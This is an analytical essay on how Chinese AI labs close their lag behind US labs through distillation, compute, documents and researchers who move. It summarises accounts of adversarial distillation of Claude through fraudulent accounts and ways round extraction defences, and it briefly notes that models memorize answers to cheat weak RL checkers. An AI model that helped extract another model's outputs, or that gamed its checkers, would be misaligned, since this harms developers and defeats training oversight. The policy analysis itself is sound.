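|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
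| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. Smaller models can store less knowledge, and 800,000 worked solutions can't make up for that. A lab short of chips therefore gains less from distillation, because it can't train or run a large student.

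How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. In Epoch AI's comparison, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach a given GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach a given MATH score. Over a broad range of skills, Epoch AI expects a saving of several times. Its evidence includes Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

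### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A further report in September covered five Chinese firms and more than 180 million messages over five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of those messages.

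Anthropic counted exchanges, each of them a prompt and its reply. To compare them with DeepSeek's four billion tokens, Epoch AI borrowed the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's suggestion of 10,000 tokens per exchange. The third column applies that rate to each company:

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
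| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agent tasks, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | 1.5 trillion | Software engineering, long tasks |

The true average could be well above or below 10,000, but the differences between companies are too large for that to matter. DeepSeek collected less than half as much as it used to teach Qwen, so Claude's outputs could have supplied only a small part of DeepSeek's training data. MiniMax collected about 30 times as much as the Qwen experiment used, and Alibaba several hundred times as much.

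This channel also works faster than any lab could hire and settle in a new engineer. Anthropic writes that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But it describes its evidence, including network addresses, payment patterns and account data that it traced to particular researchers, and it says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. OpenAI similarly alleged, in a disclosure quoted by Just Security, that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect US models' outputs and got round its access restrictions. The White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo of 23 April, and later said that Moonshot had used illicitly obtained data to train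 Kimi K3.

The Chinese embassy called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded", according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026), and Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. A columnist in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) argues that US companies routinely distil one another's models, and points out that the White House concedes in its memo that the copies don't match the original's full performance.

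Both points are fair, but neither addresses the charge of unauthorised access at scale, which is how CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, separates "adversarial" distillation from the ordinary kind. The best evidence that the channel matters comes from the Chinese company ByteDance. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told his AI staff not to distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased his reason as being that distilling Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake.

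### Why a lab still needs its own reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful actions more likely. For a coding task, the checker can be a set of tests the program must pass. US companies now devote more than half their compute to such methods, up from 5% in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times.

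Distillation can give a student model a head start here, but it can't replace practice. The teacher's recorded solutions cover only the situations that arose in its own work. On a long task, the student makes different mistakes and ends up in situations the recordings don't cover, so it has to learn how to recover by trial and error. Epoch AI, following Lambert, concludes that a lab that wants reasoning to hold up across many kinds of task will probably have to build its own training environments and run its own reinforcement learning at scale.

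A rival's model can still help a lab prepare for reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, labs used Claude to generate tens of thousands of training tasks, and DeepSeek used it to grade answers. The distilling lab then runs the training on its own chips, with its own software for thousands of simultaneous attempts. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese labs distilled from Claude "just to be fast" instead of building that infrastructure. The shortcut may hurt them later, because they missed the experience of building it.

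### Epoch AI's case that compute outweighs copying

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI asks whether a lab could make up a tenfold disadvantage by using its chips more efficiently. It argues that a new technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged, so only gains that favour the lab with less compute can narrow it.

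Poorer labs probably have no advantage in inventing better methods. Scarcity does push Chinese engineers towards efficiency, but leading labs use most of their compute for experiments, and richer labs can run more of them. OpenAI and Google developed reasoning models and most of the other big advances.

Copying published or rumoured methods helps both sides, since US labs read Chinese papers too. Economists find that companies benefit from rivals' research. In one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when others working on similar technology spend 10% more on research. That estimate is of market value rather than compute, but Epoch AI doubts that an effect of that size could offset a tenfold gap in compute.

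Distillation is the exception, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI estimates that it narrows the tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. The author calls this a weak guess from patchy evidence and says another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change the estimate. He also thinks the lag has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has.

Export controls are only part of the reason for that compute gap. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, lack capital as well as chips.

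### Testing the Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to put these effects into months, and ChinaTalk gives the fullest account of its latest estimate. The leading US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the US labs about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates from evidence such as the R1 experiments that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the observed lag.

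Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if every doubling of compute is worth the same time, each is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months, and recovering 6.5 months takes two doublings. This agrees with 80,000 Hours, which describes IFP's estimate of distillation as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Under the same assumption, a compute advantage of *R* gives a lead of 3.25 × log₂(*R*) months before any copying.

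The inputs are much less certain. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress put the US advantage at ten times rather than 16 and the actual lead at about eight months. Citing a US industry estimate, it said stopping distillation would add another seven. A tenfold advantage would then give a 15-month lead without distillation. The later estimate implies only 10.8 months for the same advantage.

Other analysts start from a smaller ratio still. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* works with about five times, and points out that both countries split their chips among many companies and uses. At 3.25 months per doubling, the ratio largely determines how much copying there is to explain:

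| US compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Recovery needed for a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6 months |

At a ratio of five, compute explains the whole lag, leaving little for distillation or hiring to explain. The higher ratios are the better guide here because IFP compares leading labs, whereas a national total includes chips that no frontier lab uses. But according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run, so one well-supplied Chinese lab can come closer to the frontier than the average ratio suggests.

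The rate of 3.25 months is no more certain. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute catches up to a given level once its own effective compute, meaning chips multiplied by efficiency, has grown 16-fold. Doing that in thirteen months implies growth of about 13-fold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that the cost of reaching a level others have already reached might fall much faster. At that rate, the same disadvantage would delay the follower by about eight months. At threefold a year, which the same page treats as too low, the delay would be two and a half years. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions can shift estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

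The estimate for distillation also depends on the benchmark used to calibrate it. Distillation recovers 3.25 months if it doubles a lab's effective compute, and 8.4 months at the sixfold upper bound from Olmo 3. Calibrating on MATH alone would imply that distillation erases the whole disadvantage, but the observed lag rules that out.

Two other published figures add little support. Saif Khan, now at the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, told the Hindustan Times that without distillation a gap of three to six months could almost double. Khan co-wrote IFP's August report, so his figure isn't independent of it. Anthropic, which would benefit from both measures, argues in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 that stopping distillation and closing loopholes in chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

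IFP's figure of 6.5 months is best read as the middle of a range from about three to eight months. Distillation is probably the largest of the channels that don't require anyone to move, but the evidence doesn't establish how large it is.

### The clampdowns of late 2026

The US government and US labs have since acted against both rented chips and distillation. By the Institute for Progress's count, US companies and their allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China does. The gap in what each side can use is far smaller, because Chinese labs buy, smuggle and rent US-designed chips. Renting is the fastest-growing route. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on rented servers and fly home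 with it.

In the autumn of 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on data centres that rent capacity to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu has delayed its releases and that data centres in the region now have idle chips.

Judging by IFP's own figures, the direct loss would be modest. According to Live Trading News, a second-hand source, IFP expected China to have access to the equivalent of 8.8 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. Losing all the rented chips would cut the total by about a third, which would add less than two months to the lag at 3.25 months per doubling. The loss could be greater for a lab like Moonshot, which the White House says trained Kimi K3 on rented chips in Thailand.

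Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and using automated filters to spot attempts to extract it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. It also charges for requests that its models refuse, so failed attempts cost money. The Hindustan Times reports that these measures might cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue.

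A 99% cut to the 180 million messages that five Chinese firms collected in five months would still leave 1.8 million, or about 18 billion tokens at Lambert's rate. That is more than four times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students. Matching a frontier model in all areas takes far more data than that experiment did, but volume alone won't determine whether the defences work. Losing the reasoning text may hurt rivals more than losing messages, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling without it.

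Distillers can also get round the defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers in China, some of whom sell their customers' Claude sessions as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and student models that learned from the reconstructions improved greatly. In coding work, the steps a model takes remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden, and a lab can check the resulting code by running it. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

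If distillation shortens the lag by about six months, and the defences against it hold, the lag should approach 13 months during 2027. It would be hard to attribute that change to the defences, because the chip rules tightened at the same time. Analysts could run a cleaner test by comparing the later models of ByteDance, which stopped distilling by choice, with those of Chinese labs that carried on.

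### What is left for people to explain

If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months and Chinese labs trail by only seven, they are making up six months by other means. Estimates of distillation's contribution range from three months to more than six, which leaves at most about three months for everything else, including papers, theft, Chinese labs' own inventions and researchers who move. If the compute advantage is tenfold, distillation could account for all the time made up.

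Any conversion from chips to months assumes that both sides use chips equally well, so the result doesn't show that people contribute almost nothing. Chinese labs stay nearly as good partly because US methods keep reaching them, and the calculation takes that know-how as given. If Chinese labs lost enough of it to need twice the compute for the same result, their lag would grow by 3.25 months, on top of any effect from distillation.

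How much of that know-how moves with people depends on what the other channels leave out. Open weights don't include the data recipe, and distillation copies a model's behaviour but not the software or judgement needed to run reinforcement learning at scale. Papers seldom describe failed experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu spend most of their training budgets on experiments, so an engineer who already knew which ones to skip could save them a lot of compute.

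## What researchers carry that documents do not

An engineer who has helped train a frontier model knows things that labs don't publish. Some are secrets that the engineer could write on one page if the employment contract allowed it. Others are skills, which a rival can get only by working with someone who has them or by learning them from scratch. Mobility controls have more effect on skills, because an engineer can email a secret without moving.

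### What a frontier engineer knows

Knowing which ideas failed saves compute, which can be converted into months of progress. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its compute for experiments, and a new hire can tell it which fifth of them to skip. The lab then needs only 88 chips for work that used to take 100. At 3.25 months of progress per doubling of compute, the rate behind the Institute for Progress's estimates, that saving equals about 0.6 months. Skipping half of the experiments would save 1.7 months. These percentages are invented, and a real hire would sometimes be wrong, since an idea that failed in one lab because of a software bug may work in another.

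Experience also helps when a training run goes wrong. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall during training. Sometimes it jumps or stops falling. The cause may be a batch of corrupted text, a chip that returns wrong numbers, a bug in the code that splits the model across thousands of chips, or a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that is too high. These faults can produce very similar loss curves. Someone who has seen a dozen such failures knows what to check first, and when to leave the run alone because the loss will recover. With 10,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, a day spent checking the wrong thing costs $480,000.

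Small tests can mislead, so engineers also need to know which results will hold in a larger run. Suppose the loss under recipe A is 3.0 × *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of compute, and under recipe B it is 3.1 × *C*^(−0.06). Recipe A has the lower loss at *C* = 1 and *C* = 10, but the two are equal at about *C* = 27, and at *C* = 1,000 recipe B's loss is 2.05 against 2.12 for recipe A. A lab that ran only the small tests would have chosen the wrong recipe. Real methods can behave this way, and Epoch AI notes that the transformer saves more compute the larger the training run. To avoid this mistake, labs test at several sizes and extend the trend. An engineer who has been through several scale-ups knows which trends failed to hold at larger sizes.

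In reinforcement learning, the hard part is writing tasks that teach the model something and that it can't cheat on. If the checker for a coding task tries only ten known inputs, the model can memorize the ten answers. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because the model learns little if nearly every attempt ends the same way. When a share *p* of attempts succeed, the variance of the outcomes is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half succeed and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. Tasks therefore become less useful as the model improves and starts to solve them nearly every time. A rival can buy or steal a finished set of tasks, but it then needs people who can write the next one.

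The hardest skill to describe is choosing which experiment to run next. Every lab has more ideas than it has the chips to test, and researchers call the ability to choose well "taste". Chinese labs don't obviously lack it. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's own inventions as a sign of great research taste.

Only part of what researchers carry is tacit. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and so pass on in documents or computer files. A list of failed ideas and a set of training tasks both meet that definition. Knowing how to diagnose a training run that is going wrong, or which experiment to choose, mostly doesn't.

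### Copying a laser

The classic study of this kind of knowledge is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simple version could make another in a few days.

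Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried. One group outside his sample built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. They also had to learn from someone who had built one. Two people described failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

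Even the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British team found them impossible to make. Another British team built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American team built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that co-operation could have saved the first British team perhaps six months and £2,000.

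Of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, only four involved a longer stay, such as a visiting fellowship or a student placement. The other eight relied on visits and telephone calls, which a ban on hiring would not have stopped. But the laser builders could talk fairly freely, even though several held things back from competitors and one said that he had always told the truth "but not the whole truth". A frontier lab's engineer who coached a rival by telephone would be breaking a contract and possibly the law, so in AI, know-how is more likely to move through a change of job.

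Collins chose a new field full of visible apparatus, which he says was unusually well suited to his argument. Strong laboratories also needed less help. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. The delay could be far longer across a political divide. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Western physicists first managed to repeat them in the summer of 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

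### Copying a bomb

Physicists underestimated the practical side of nuclear weapons as well. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, because the job would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, includes a chapter written with Spinardi on what happened when other countries followed. Its dates are approximate:

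| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Contact with people who had designed a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | None, but detailed documents |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | More than 20 former Los Alamos staff |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | None |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | Very little |

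The Soviet team worked from a detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence. Copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

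British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos had to leave their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to skip most of the work of building a bomb. It still took them five years. In 1944 they had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together, but by 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. The scientists knew what the parts of the bomb were but often not how to make them. For example, none of them could make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode.

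Britain had people with first-hand experience, yet it took a year longer to build an atomic bomb than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. This doesn't prove that documents are worth more than people, because Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. Every country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. For this reason, MacKenzie rules out any conclusion of the form "it takes x months". A safer conclusion is that both countries had to redo most of the engineering, even with a blueprint or twenty insiders.

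Some evidence suggests that tacit knowledge is not always a barrier. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory picked three young physicists in the 1960s for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but only on paper. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still took several years to master the implosion system, which squeezes the core until it explodes. Three of the four countries that followed the United States in building hydrogen bombs made the step from an atomic bomb faster than the Americans had, so tacit knowledge may matter most when a country builds its first bomb.

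### Does AI resemble these cases?

AI is easier to copy than either device in two respects. First, a lab that has the same code, data and type of chip will get nearly the same model, and if something goes wrong, its engineers can compare the two versions line by line, which the group whose laser would not run could not do. Second, a small training experiment can finish in hours, so a team that learns from ten experiments a week can work out by trial and error a good deal of what a visitor would have told it.

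The comparison holds better for the largest training runs. These take weeks or months and occupy most of a lab's chips, so a lab has little room for mistakes. The code also depends on the machines, and software tuned for one type of chip and network needs rework on another. The person who tuned it may know why each setting is there, but often doesn't. One of the laser's builders had four conflicting theories of how it worked. AI engineers too may know that a recipe works without knowing which parts matter, which limits what they can write down or teach.

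Researchers' experience should therefore matter least for algorithmic ideas that can be explained in a paragraph, and most for keeping a very large training run working and for building reinforcement learning at scale. But a rival can use only the experience that applies at the scale its chips allow.

### How GPT-3 reached other labs

Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, is the most detailed history of one model's spread. It follows GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but explicit copying took much longer. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, came after 23 months. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried and failed. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the company now called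 Z.ai, was probably better than GPT-3, but its developers announced it 27 months after OpenAI's paper.

The obstacles differed by lab. Cottier ranks access to compute as the largest barrier for most developers and expertise as the second. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a companion piece, specifies that this means the expertise to overcome the difficulties of training large models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but were delayed because they did not realise how useful such a model would be until they read OpenAI's paper.

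Cottier also estimated how far skill can replace money. In 2022, a developer with about $10 million for compute needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them to reproduce GPT-3. A developer with about $2 million needed the talent and hardware of one of the top three to seven labs. Part of this fivefold saving comes from owning chips instead of renting them, and the plausible ranges for the two budgets overlap ($3 million to $30 million and $0.5 million to $5 million). Labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since trained many large models, so one more veteran would save them much less than one would have saved a newcomer in 2022.

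Cottier's study can't show how much of GPT-3's spread came from people changing jobs. It concentrated on papers, replication and ordinary follow-up research, and left out staff leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a role by then. Labs published more in 2020 than they do now, so job changes may matter more today.

### Files without their owner

People who change jobs can take both skills and documents, and governments often treat the two as one problem. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows the difference. Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together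 as one supercomputer.

Accounts differ on how much the former Google engineer took. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors spoke of more than 500 files at trial, but an earlier indictment alleged over 1,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives about 14,000 pages, of which 105, or less than 1%, contained trade secrets. Page counts are therefore a poor guide to what a rival could gain.

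While still working at Google, Ding founded a company in China to build systems for training large AI models. In one document, the company claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He was offering investors his own know-how as well as a copy of the design. His lawyers argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the files, so the case doesn't show whether either the files or his know-how would have been enough alone.

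The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced in January 2026 that a jury had convicted Ding on seven counts of espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Only the trade-secret counts still stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported the judge's ruling on 20 August. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

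A mobility control would have done little to protect the files. Once they were in a private cloud account, anyone with Ding's password could have opened them from another country, even if an exit ban had kept him in California. Refusing his student visa in 2010 would have prevented the theft, but a visa officer would have had to foresee it twelve years ahead. Limiting who can open and copy sensitive files is a more direct defence, and it applies to every employee, whatever their nationality.

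### How quickly a leaver's knowledge ages

A person who leaves a lab stops learning its new secrets, and the ones they already know lose value as others discover them. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the scaling research behind it, another group would have found one or the other after about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

Suppose that half of a leaver's secrets become known to the rival every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still worth having is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Using Cottier's estimate for *h*, and the two ends of his range, gives these results:

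| Months since leaving | *h* = 1 | *h* = 6 | *h* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 71% | 89% |
| 6 | 2% | 50% | 79% |
| 12 | Under 0.1% | 25% | 63% |
| 24 | Under 0.1% | 6% | 40% |

By the central estimate, what a researcher knew would lose three-quarters of its value during a one-year ban on joining a competitor. But the range is wide, and Cottier was judging a single breakthrough in 2020, when few groups were working on very large language models. Many more groups work on them now, which should shorten the time rivals need to catch up, as DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's o1 suggests. Greater secrecy has the opposite effect. Some secrets also last only until their owner chooses to publish them. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine.

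Chinese labs will probably need nine to fourteen months to match what US labs have today. An engineer who leaves a US lab now can help a Chinese lab catch up sooner, but once that lab has reached the same level by its own route, much of what the engineer knew about getting there is out of date. Ideas that the US lab had tried but not yet used in a product would stay useful somewhat longer.

Changes in method can make a researcher's knowledge obsolete before others discover it. Since early 2024, US companies have moved most of their compute to reinforcement learning and similar methods. A researcher who left before that shift, even with a perfect memory of pre-training, would know little about the work that now uses most of the chips.

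Better tools and chips also reduce the value of experience. Cottier estimates that the total compute cost of developing GPT-3, including trial and error, was $49 million, and that of OPT-175B two years later was $6 million. Part of the drop came from newer chips, which were up to six times more efficient. He also credits published methods and open-source software with making the job technically easier, and anyone could use those without hiring someone who had worked on GPT-3.

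Skills probably stay useful longer than secrets. An engineer who can tell a faulty chip from a bad learning rate can still do so after the model's design changes, and can teach colleagues to do it. But even a lasting skill can matter less once firms sell what it produces. In 1971 a laboratory that wanted a TEA laser needed help from someone who had built one, but by the time Collins published his study, two or three firms were selling them.

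## Who has moved to Chinese labs and what followed

Most of the Chinese researchers who could take frontier know-how back to China have stayed in the United States. A few of the minority who returned now run Chinese labs, so the number of returnees alone is a poor measure of how much know-how has moved.

### How many have gone back

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) is the most careful count, and it follows the same people over time. It started from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were at US institutions at the time. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Moves to China therefore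 averaged about 1.7% of the group a year.

Ten of the 100 people returned, but with a sample this small, the true share for researchers of this kind could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. The sample also leaves out engineers who don't publish, anyone who had gone home before 2019 and anyone who reached the United States later.

The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. Among the Chinese researchers who had earned graduate degrees abroad, 28% were working in China, compared with 12% of such authors in 2019.

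Both results can be right. Sheehan and Zhuang's 10% is the share of one fixed group who went to China over six years. The Economist's 28% is the share of a new group who were in China in 2025, regardless of when they returned or where they had studied, so it isn't the share of Chinese researchers abroad who went home in any one year.

Some of the rise The Economist reports may come from changes in who publishes. The magazine warns that leading US talent increasingly works in secretive labs, and people who stop publishing drop out of the sample. Suppose the 2019 conference had 100 foreign-trained Chinese authors, 12 in China and 88 abroad. If no one else returned to China, 57 of the 88 would have to stop publishing at the conference for the share in China to reach 28%. Secrecy is unlikely to have removed that many, so returns probably did become more common.

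Researchers may also return to China late in their careers. *China AI Atlas*, an early-version website that maps researchers' careers, shows a meaningful number of returns among people who went abroad years ago, while more recent leavers are often still in temporary research posts or first jobs. If that pattern holds, more of Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 researchers will eventually go back.

Stated plans are a weaker guide. Mint reports that in an official annual census covering all fields, four in five of the 6,700 Chinese nationals who earned US research doctorates in the year to June 2024 intended to stay. In a LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas, 59% planned to go home in 2025, up from 38% a year earlier. The two groups differ because the survey covered students in every country, most of whom had not yet looked for a job.

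According to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, for every 30 Chinese researchers who worked on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person in China had made the opposite journey. The article is about China's efforts to recruit foreigners, so the ratio appears to exclude Chinese researchers who returned home. If it did include them, it would imply that only about 3% had gone home, a third of the share Sheehan and Zhuang found.

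The largest totals mostly count people with no connection to frontier labs. China's Education Ministry counted 535,600 students who returned in 2025, across all subjects and levels. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* counts returning scientists in all fields, 31 in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Most of the moves that make the news are academic. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a black-hole physicist, a neurobiologist and an energy scientist. Ling Haibin, an AI researcher on the list, left Stony Brook University for Westlake University.

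Recruiters have counted more than 30 senior AI researchers returning to China in a year. That total depends on whom they call senior, and they benefit if the market looks busy. But it fits the slower rate of 1.7% a year. At that rate, 30 returns would imply a pool of about 1,800 comparable researchers in the United States, which is not implausible.

### Why a small flow can still matter

Returnees are more likely to get a senior post. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees, two founded start-ups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. Of the 87 who stayed, three founded companies in the United States. That is about 3%, compared with 20% of the returnees, a wide gap even though the numbers are tiny.

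The offers that succeed tend to be for bigger jobs, because a researcher with a good job in California has little reason to leave for an equivalent one in Beijing. Mint describes a Beijing headhunter whose clients let him promise salaries that match or exceed Silicon Valley pay. It also describes returnees who felt that being Chinese made it harder to reach leadership roles in the United States. Across the sciences, Stanford SCCEI finds that the strongest performers among Chinese scientists in the United States became about three percentage points more likely to return than weaker ones between 2003 and 2022.

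Even if the return rate is low, returnees could have a large effect on a few labs, because someone who decides which data a lab uses or which experiments it drops affects the work of hundreds of engineers. But a senior title doesn't indicate how much know-how a researcher brought. The five professors will influence frontier models mainly through their students, which takes years.

Anyone counting moves from news reports also has to distinguish between two researchers named Yao Shunyu. One studied at Tsinghua University and earned a doctorate at Princeton, where he worked on ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. VietTimes' *Rời OpenAI về Trung Quốc ở tuổi 27* reports that he joined OpenAI in August 2024 and left for Tencent, the Chinese internet company, in late 2025. The other left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, so his move took no know-how to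 China. *America is foolishly waving goodbye to thousands of Chinese boffins* reports that he attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's implication that China was an "adversarial nation".

### Labs with a senior returnee

A simple test of a senior hire's effect would compare the change in the lab's lag with the change over the same period at a similar lab that made no such hire. If the first lab cut its lag from 14 months to ten while the second went from eight to seven, the hire's estimated effect would be three months. The estimate is fair only if nothing else changed at just one of the labs, and none of the four Chinese companies with the best-known returnees meets that condition.

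**Tencent** comes closest to a usable case, because Yao joined an existing lab on a known date. *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (Zheng, 2026) describes what he changed after joining in December 2025. He shifted the focus of Tencent's model team, Hunyuan, from outside leaderboards towards user experience, and had it design the model together with Yuanbao, Tencent's consumer app. Before the launch of Hy3, the team's next model, he also cut a large amount of training data that he judged useless.

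That last decision is the kind of know-how that papers seldom contain, and it could take effect quickly. Tencent released a preview of Hy3 in April 2026, four months after Yao arrived, and the full model by early July. The company says the full version made half as many common-sense errors as the preview, and a senior Tencent executive called Hy3 a great improvement on what came before. Neither assessment is independent, and Yao oversaw both versions, so the drop in errors doesn't show how much his arrival improved Tencent's models.

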